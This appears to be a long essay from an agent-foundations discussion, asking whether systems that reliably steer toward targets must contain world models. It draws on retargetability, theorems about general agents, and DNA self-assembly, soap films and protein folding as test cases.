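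This account may be right about what goals are, but it can't supply the condition that the conjecture needs. Water molecules behave the same way when they freeze in a freezer tray, where the ice benefits someone, as on a remote lake, where it may benefit no one. A condition that can hold or fail without any change in the system or its behaviour can't make a world model inside the system more likely.

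Unlike the bowl, many governors have a spring that can be adjusted to make the engine settle at a new speed, with the same arms and valve.

### Changing the target and keeping the means

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls this property retargetability. He asks whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target set while leaving it just as reliable. Altering a few memory registers is enough to retarget a robot that moves a vase, but no such change will generally make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. Flint counts a tree as intermediate, because giving it leaves of a new shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. But the tree began as a single cell, and a change to its DNA at that stage could have altered every leaf.

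Retargetability can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets that small changes can select. A thermostat whose dial runs from 5 to 30 °C in half-degree steps has 51 settings, or 5.7 bits. The thermostat did not choose its set point, just as people do not choose to feel hunger or thirst. Mayr considers the origin of a program irrelevant to its definition, although he came to regard human artifacts as mere analogues of goal-directed systems. The second premise requires only that the target could have been different.

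Thermostats are a harder case for anyone defending the conjecture by appealing to retargetability. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. Its owner can change the target temperature, and it brings a room to that target from many starting temperatures, but no search process could use the bent strip to compare plans. So even if steering requires retargetability, being retargetable doesn't make a system likely to have a world model.

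Crystals are also less fixed than the argument assumes. Above roughly 2,100 atmospheres, water freezes into ice III, which has a different lattice from ordinary ice. This isn't retargeting in Flint's sense, because it requires squeezing the whole sample rather than changing a small part of it. But a microscopic seed can also change the result. A trace of Form II can determine which form of ritonavir crystallizes, and the molecules attach and detach in much the same way whichever form is growing. Choosing between two forms is one bit of retargetability. Control over a crystal's orientation provides about 20 bits, so by this measure a seed retargets freezing water more finely than a dial retargets a thermostat.

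So the argument fails as it stands, because many crystals could have reached a different end state by the same means. Its defenders can still point to a difference in how the target is specified. Growing a lattice with a given orientation requires a piece of lattice that already has it, whereas a thermostat can be set to 20 °C before anything is at that temperature. The setting represents the temperature without being an example of it, much as DNA represents a protein. Specifying a target this way seems closer to what people mean by a goal than any count of bits. Programmable materials make the distinction less clear, however, because their designers encode a shape in molecules that don't resemble it.

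### What competence at many goals reveals

A thermostat accepts only temperatures as targets. Retargetability does have consequences for the agents that Richens and colleagues consider, which accept a far wider range of goals. In their setting, every state of the world can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal can combine several steps in order or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so a competent robot's choices reveal something about those probabilities.

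The proof uses such choices to measure a probability. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and that the door then closes again. A robot can meet its goal either by turning left and then opening the door at least k times in 50 presses, or by turning right and then opening it fewer than k times. An optimal robot turns left for every k up to 15 and right for every k from 16 on. From these choices alone, an observer can infer that the probability of a press opening the door is close to 15/50.

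We can still learn a good deal from the choices of a less than optimal robot. If it succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible robot, the only one of these choices it can get wrong is at k = 15, where turning left succeeds 55% of the time and turning right 45%. That mistake shifts the estimate by only 0.02.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to pursue goals with more steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents with a narrower range of goals.

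A process with one target escapes the theorem in one of two ways, depending on what counts as an action. If freezing is the only thing the water can do, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes at least two actions. If staying liquid also counts as an action, the water fails whenever that is the goal, so its failure rate δ is 1. The bound on the error of the recovered probabilities has 1 − δ in its denominator, so it becomes infinite. Because the water freezes whatever the goal, it makes no choices from which an observer could learn about its surroundings.

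Having a single target isn't always enough to escape, however. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), Harwood, Faustino and Altair consider a policy that is optimal for just one reward function, which gives each state a number for how good it is. The world has n states and m possible actions in each, and at first every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. They prove that learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly

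n log₂ m

bits of information about the world. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits. It is only a small part of the truth, since a full description of such a world contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world in which one policy is best into an equally likely world in which another policy is best. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds, and learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to that share. The amount of narrowing is the same for every reward function that gives some states a higher reward than others.

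The result is consistent with the finding of Richens and colleagues that the choices of agents whose goals concern only the next step place no limits on any single transition probability. A choice can rank two actions without limiting the probabilities of either. Similarly, learning that Anna is taller than Ben rules out half the possibilities but sets no upper or lower limit on Anna's height.

This theorem also requires no information for a crystal with only one possible action, because m is then 1 and the formula gives 0 bits. The formula also doesn't cover a world in which everything ends up in the same state whatever anyone does, since all policies do equally well there. Harwood and colleagues can set such worlds aside because their share of all possible worlds is zero. But worlds close to this, where the best action in each state is only slightly better than the others, have a share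 above zero. An optimal policy must still choose the best action in every state, but a policy that ignores the state does almost as well. A strong attractor therefore still allows near-perfect results without information.

The 46 bits also don't show that anything in the agent acquired or used them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A plumber who knows this can work out the pipe's width by measuring the rock, even though the fit is an accident.

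### Changing how the world responds

Kenton and colleagues describe an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. To tell the rock from an agent, they imagine a wider pipe, in which the rock would stay the same size. But a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one, and ice on the floor makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

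0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. Suppose the ice becomes so slick that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will try to go left. Now suppose that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

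A crystal fails this test because molecules would go on attaching even if someone scraped off each new layer as it formed, so that attaching no longer made the crystal grow. A thermostat also fails. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. By the same reasoning, ritonavir crystals pass only together with Abbott's chemists, because the chemists changed their procedure when Form I stopped appearing.

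The test also excludes systems that the conjecture ought to cover. Kenton and colleagues accept that only the training process passes, and that once training ends, the policy will generally fail because it no longer adapts. A finished chess program could steer nearly every game toward checkmate and still fail. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also points out a technical flaw. The method finds an agent in a causal model written with special variables that describe how each part works, but not in the same model written without them.

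Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who thought Flint's essay left out learning, proposed a related requirement with the formula "agency = optimization + learning", where learning lets an agent succeed in many different universes. Success in many universes doesn't by itself exclude freezing, since water freezes in many different surroundings, so the universes must include some that call for opposite actions. A thermostat could meet this stricter requirement if it checked whether the room warmed up after it turned its switch on, and reversed its own wiring if the room got colder. It would then work with both heaters and coolers. No fixed response to the temperature works for both, so the thermostat would have to store one bit of information about what its switch does, which is a very simple model.

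A 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. It shows that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. Suppose a lamp and a fan in a greenhouse always come on together because one triggers the other. An agent that only receives new goals there doesn't need to know which triggers which, but an agent that must cope after someone removes the lamp does.

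Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks often alter a supposed model and check that the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that requiring this comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. Similarly, if the conjecture's premise required a system to adapt whenever its actions began to have different effects, it would be easy to prove that the system contains a model, but the proof would establish little because the premise would come close to assuming one.

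### The view that goals are attractors

Some researchers see no sharp line between goals and attractors. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen regards a goal as an attractor that lies far from equilibrium. Ice in cold surroundings is at equilibrium, so it would not count, but convection rolls and Bedau's whirlpool seem to fit the description. One advantage is that nobody has to say where goals first appear in the series from whirlpools to bacteria to people. The drawback is that having a goal no longer implies that anything can go well or badly for the system.

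The history of physics gives this view some support. Before Newton, scholars held that stones fall and smoke rises because each is heading for its natural place. According to Suppes, Nagel cited this in 1961 as a reason to doubt that the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Nagel's condition is open to the same doubt, since it refers to the laws of nature that people know. Retargetability is less open to this doubt, because whether a small change sends a system to a different end state doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the system.

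A more radical objection is that one can call any outcome a target. Physicists can describe even a thrown ball as if it selected the path that gives a certain quantity an extreme value. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign a world model and a set of preferences to a purely random policy. But such labels fail when someone intervenes. If we call the final layout of the balls on Flint's billiard table the target, a nudge will usually change that layout, and no small adjustment will make the balls settle reliably in a layout we choose.

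Dovetail, Altair and Harwood's research group, accepts the attractor view for optimization but not for agency. *Defining optimization* concedes that attractors are optimizers, though dull ones, because most people are interested in optimization only when it is unusual, surprising or impressive. It calls the more interesting class of optimizers "agents". Kosoy also thought that Flint had simply defined an attractor, and that his clause about disturbances was redundant, because a system that is pushed but stays in its basin still reaches the attractor.

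If Dovetail is right, crystals refute the claim that every optimizer contains a world model. This barely weakens the conjecture, provided that someone can define an agent without mentioning models. The definitions proposed so far conflict even on the thermostat, which is retargetable but fails the test of Kenton and colleagues.

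## Self-assembly toward designed targets

Chemists can now design molecules that assemble into a crystal with an arrangement chosen in advance, much as engineers design a thermostat to reach a temperature its owner chooses. The molecules attach and detach without guidance, as water molecules do when ice forms.

DNA suits this work because its binding rules are simple. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C with G, so two strands bind firmly only where their sequences are complementary. Laboratories can order strands with almost any sequence, so they can choose which strands will bind to each other.

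### Crystals that compute as they grow

A DNA tile is a short strand, or a small bundle of strands, with four binding sites called sticky ends. It works like a square with a different sequence on each side. Slightly below the structure's melting temperature, a tile that binds by one side soon falls off, while a tile that binds by two usually stays. So a tile that lands in the corner between two earlier tiles stays only if it matches both.

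This rule is enough for tiles to carry out logic. One sequence stands for 0 and another for 1, and there are four tiles, one for each pair of digits (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each tile has its pair on its two lower sides and the XOR of the pair on both upper sides. It stays attached only where its lower sides match the two tiles below, and its upper sides then provide the input for the next row. If the bottom row contains a single 1 among 0s, the next row contains 11, the one after that 101, and then 1111. As more rows grow, the pattern becomes a Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of triangles within triangles. Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004), in *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*, grew such patterns from a long strand that served as the bottom row. The results included recognizable triangles of 100 to 200 correct tiles, although between 1% and 10% of the tiles were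 wrong.

The strand at the bottom is a seed. Growth starts from it, as ice grows from a seed crystal, but it also supplies the input to the computation.

*Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (Woods, Doty and colleagues, 2019) describes a library of 355 DNA tiles that can run any of 2⁴⁴ circuits, about 17 trillion, on six binary digits. To run one, the researchers picked about 100 of the tiles, added seeds that carried the six digits, and kept the mixture at about 50.7 °C for a day or more. A tube grew from each seed, and each new layer applied the circuit to the layer before it. At this temperature, tiles attach to a seeded tube but rarely start one by themselves.

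One circuit sorts the digits by swapping neighbours that are out of order. Another determines whether the number of 1s is odd, and it gave the right answer for all 64 inputs. Others recognize multiples of 3, count to 63, or turn a biased coin into a fair one. All 21 circuits worked on the first try, with 1,419 errors in about 4.6 million attachments, or one wrong tile in 3,200. Much of this accuracy comes from proofreading, which replaces each logical tile with four physical ones. After a wrong tile attaches, the next tile can't match everything around it, so growth stalls there and the wrong tile has time to fall off. Starting growth was less reliable, and 39% of the seeds produced no tube.

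Like Ashby's eight-state machine, these circuits take many starting states to fewer final ones. The odd-or-even circuit takes 64 possible inputs to two final patterns, so the uncertainty about the newest layer falls from 6 bits to 1. Sorting leaves 2.3 bits, because the final pattern depends only on the number of 1s in the input. The tube as a whole loses no information, since a good enough microscope can still show the input at the seed end.

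The tiles are also far easier to retarget than ice. Choosing a circuit takes 44 bits and choosing an input takes 6 more, while specifying the orientation of an ice seed takes about 20. Woods and colleagues knew of only three interesting circuits when they ordered the strands, and they devised or stumbled on the other 18 later. A tile seed, unlike an ice seed, can carry digits that don't resemble what grows from them. So someone can specify a crystal's target in code without the crystal containing a model of its surroundings.

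### Recognizing pictures by nucleation

In Woods's tubes, the seed carries the input. Evans, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern recognition in the nucleation kinetics of non-equilibrium self-assembly*, left out the seed and encoded the input in the tile concentrations. Their 917 tiles can form three flat shapes, called H, A and M, and 371 of the tiles belong to more than one shape, with different neighbours in each.

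A nucleus forms at a rate roughly proportional to the product of its tiles' concentrations. In one set of experiments, Evans and colleagues raised the concentration of some of the shared tiles from 50 to 880 nanomolar, a factor of 17.6. If a nucleus of H contains five of these tiles, it should form 17.6⁵, or about 1.7 million, times as often. If the same tiles are scattered in A, so that no nucleus of A contains more than two, nuclei of A should form at most about 310 times as often. H therefore starts growing first and uses up tiles that A and M also need. About half of the 37 concentration patterns of this kind robustly selected the intended shape, and Evans and colleagues could not determine why the others failed.

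They then used the mixture to classify pictures of 30 by 30 pixels. Each pixel's shade set the concentration of one tile. The 18 training pictures fell into three arbitrary groups of six. Group H, for instance, included pictures of the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, the physicist John Hopfield and a horse. During 150 hours of slow cooling, all 18 mixtures produced more of the correct shape than of any other, and 13 were more than 80% selective. Classification also worked for pictures with random speckles and for all but one of the partly hidden pictures, but for only three of six digits in new handwriting.

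There are 3¹⁸, or about 390 million, ways to sort 18 pictures into three groups, so specifying the correct one takes 18 log₂ 3, or about 29 bits. The tiles do not contain those bits, because the laboratory had the tiles before it trained the system. A computer simulated nucleation and searched for an assignment of pixels to tiles that would give the right shapes. The result went into the table that determines how much of each tile to add, and a test tube prepared for one picture, such as Hodgkin's portrait, contains no information about another, such as the horse.

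The concentrations are different, because the process depends on them while it runs. If the three groups are equally likely and the mixture always forms the right shape, the shape has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of mutual information with the picture. Unlike a match in a dry forest, the mixture also passes the test of swapping responses, since the shape that is right for Hodgkin is wrong for a picture in group A, and it does so without predicting anything or comparing plans. *Counting, Computing, and Pattern Recognition with Self-Assembling Non-Reciprocal DNA Tiles* (2025) extends the idea to a sequence of inputs, each of which switches the assembly from one structure to the next, as in a finite automaton.

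### Soap films and local minima

All these tiles needed careful design. A more ambitious hope is that matter could solve hard problems without it, just by settling into its lowest-energy state. The usual example is a soap film. Someone fixes pegs between two glass plates, dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out, and a film joins the pegs. Surface tension shrinks the film, so according to computing folklore it finds the shortest network that connects them. This network, called a Steiner tree, may branch at points between the pegs. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued from soap films that it must exist.

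In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested the folklore that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. He used two glass plates, copper rods as pegs, and liquid soap. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but the results were worse with more pegs, up to seven. Dipping the same pegs twice could give entirely different networks. Some films contained closed triangles, which a shortest network never contains, and some missed a peg. Others started out too long and took around ten seconds to improve.

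Four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 4 cm wide and 3 cm high show what goes wrong. Films balance where three of them meet at 120°, and there are two ways to join the pegs with such junctions. If the middle piece runs along the width, the total length is

4 + 3√3 = 9.20 cm

and if it runs along the height, the length is

3 + 4√3 = 9.93 cm

To get from the longer network to the shorter one, the middle piece has to shrink to a point, which leaves an X with a total length of 10 cm. The film would therefore have to lengthen by 0.07 cm, against surface tension, before it could shorten by 0.80 cm. If the plates are 2.5 cm apart, the extra film would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ kT of energy. Thermal motion will never provide that much, though a knock from someone's hand might. Aaronson compares such a film to a rock in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll uphill before it could reach a lower place.

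More pegs make this worse. If every peg is at the end of a branch, there are 3 possible branching patterns for four pegs, 945 for seven and about 2 × 10²⁰ for twenty. Not all of these patterns yield a balanced film, but no process in the film compares those that do.

### Shaping the energy landscape

In *A thermodynamically favoured molecular computer*, Stérin, Eshra and colleagues (2026) designed DNA strands so that the correct answer has the lowest free energy and there are few traps where they could get stuck on the way to it.

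Their computer has a long strand, the scaffold, with a row of positions along it. Several kinds of short strand compete for each position, and strands in neighbouring positions also bind to each other if their codes match. To add two numbers, each code contains a digit from each number and the carry. All the neighbours match only if the sum is correct. If two neighbours don't match, replacing one of them can move the mismatch one position along the scaffold without raising the energy. Only one kind of strand can bind at the first position, so the mismatch can't leave at that end. It moves back and forth at random until it drops off the other end. In a simple model, the time this takes grows no faster than the square of the number of positions.

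Stérin and colleagues ran ten programs on scaffolds with four positions, usually by cooling the mixture from 80 °C to 20 °C over three hours, and the yield averaged about 95%. Some calculations took under a minute but had more errors. The team also added 25-digit binary numbers, which took about an hour in easier cases and up to 14 hours in a harder one. Nobody has to measure the molecules or adjust the cooling to suit the answer. Woods and Eshra told Live Science that they change the program or the input by taking different strands from the fridge.

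The energy landscape is hard to design correctly at larger sizes. In *Scaling up Thermodynamically Favoured Scaffolded DNA Computing by Sculpting the Energy Landscape*, Petrack, Evans and colleagues analyse a program that copies one digit along the scaffold. Suppose the bond between two 1s is 5% stronger than the bond between two 0s. If the input is 0, the correct result on 25 positions has 24 bonds of strength 1. The wrong result, a 0 followed by 24 1s, loses one bond to a mismatch but has 23 bonds of strength 1.05, a total of 24.15. The wrong result is therefore more stable, so waiting longer would not help. On four positions, the correct result is more stable, with a total bond strength of 3 against 2.1.

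Petrack and colleagues prove that many programs can avoid this if they are recoded so that the energy depends almost entirely on the number of mismatches. They also prove that these computers can solve only problems in a class called NL, all of which ordinary computers can solve efficiently. So the smooth landscape doesn't give them a fast way to solve problems that are hard for ordinary computers, which is what people hoped soap films would provide.

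### Protein folding and what the sequence contains

Proteins fold on energy landscapes that no person designed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins work only after folding into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. Folding into one of them removes 158 bits of uncertainty. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10²⁸ years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second. They fold this quickly because attractions between parts of the chain favour partly correct folds over wrong ones, so most of the route runs downhill in energy.

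An arbitrary chain of amino acids would not fold as reliably as a natural protein. Aaronson thinks proteins probably evolved specifically to avoid local minima, since an organism that depended on a protein that folded unpredictably would be at a disadvantage. Evolution hasn't removed every local minimum. Prions, for example, are misfolded proteins that cause disease. He adds that there would be no reason to expect an artificial protein built to represent a hard logic problem to fold as quickly or reliably as a natural one.

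A sequence of 100 amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, can hold up to 432 bits. Some of this is information about the world. Bacteria in hot springs have proteins that stay folded at temperatures that would unfold ours, so a biologist could infer something about a bacterium's habitat from its protein sequences. The match between sequence and habitat is no accident, but the sequence doesn't change when the surroundings do, and it isn't used to select among responses. When an egg is boiled, its proteins unfold and tangle, but their sequences stay the same.

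The gene is better described as an instruction for building a chain of amino acids. Machinery in the cell reads a copy of the gene three bases at a time and adds the corresponding amino acid to the chain. Once the chain is complete, nothing reads its sequence. It folds because its atoms attract and repel one another, without using an instruction or a world model. The digits on a tile seed are closer to an instruction, because each layer of tiles responds to the code in the previous layer. Seeds without a code can also be selective. *Combinatorial Compression in Nucleobase Self-Assembly Governed by Seeding Kinetics* (2026) reports that in mixtures of the bases adenine, thymine and uracil, a ready-made crystal can determine which molecules assemble and by what route.

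The bound on blind policies does not count this built-in information, because it compares policies under fixed dynamics and designing a sequence changes the dynamics. So someone who cools a well-designed mixture can still be following a blind policy.

### Whether a planner must have come first

Flint anticipated the reply that a planner must have built his virus, much as Rischel said of the computer script. That reply is plainly true of DNA tiles. Woods and colleagues chose their sequences using a model that predicts how strongly strands bind and a program that searches for better sequences. Evans and colleagues simulated nucleation and searched for a good assignment of pixels. The models and searches ran on laboratory computers and were finished before anyone mixed the strands.

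This is still consistent with a weaker claim, that anything that steers reliably toward an unlikely target either contains a world model or owes its design to something that does. But the weaker claim gives up a lot. The conjecture is about what is inside the system, and no examination of the test tube would reveal a model. Because the weaker claim also allows for a model in the system's history, knowing only that a system steers well is not enough to conclude that it contains one.

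It is also unclear why the designer should be the more likely starting point. Another commenter under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* argued that a script is much simpler than a person, and so more likely to form by chance. A 1,000-byte script takes 8,000 bits to specify. A human genome takes about 6 billion, not counting what the person must learn to be able to program. Rischel could answer that real scripts come from programmers, not from chance. That answer requires "very likely" in the conjecture to refer to how systems actually arise, and programmers arose by evolution.

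For proteins, too, natural selection is the only candidate for a designer. If half of the variants in each generation leave no offspring, selection supplies at most 1 bit per generation by Wentworth's measure of optimization. Selection can eliminate a misfolding variant only after an organism has made it, whereas Evans's computer could reject an assignment that nobody had tried. Calling natural selection a planner therefore stretches the word to cover trial and error without prediction.

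Flint suspected that building an explicit model and searching over it is just one way to organize information for action, the one engineers happen to have settled on. Folded proteins support this view, since the process that shaped their energy landscapes seems to have used neither a model nor a search over one. The appeal to a designer also does not account for salt or ice, which have no designer and no ancestors that selection could have acted on.
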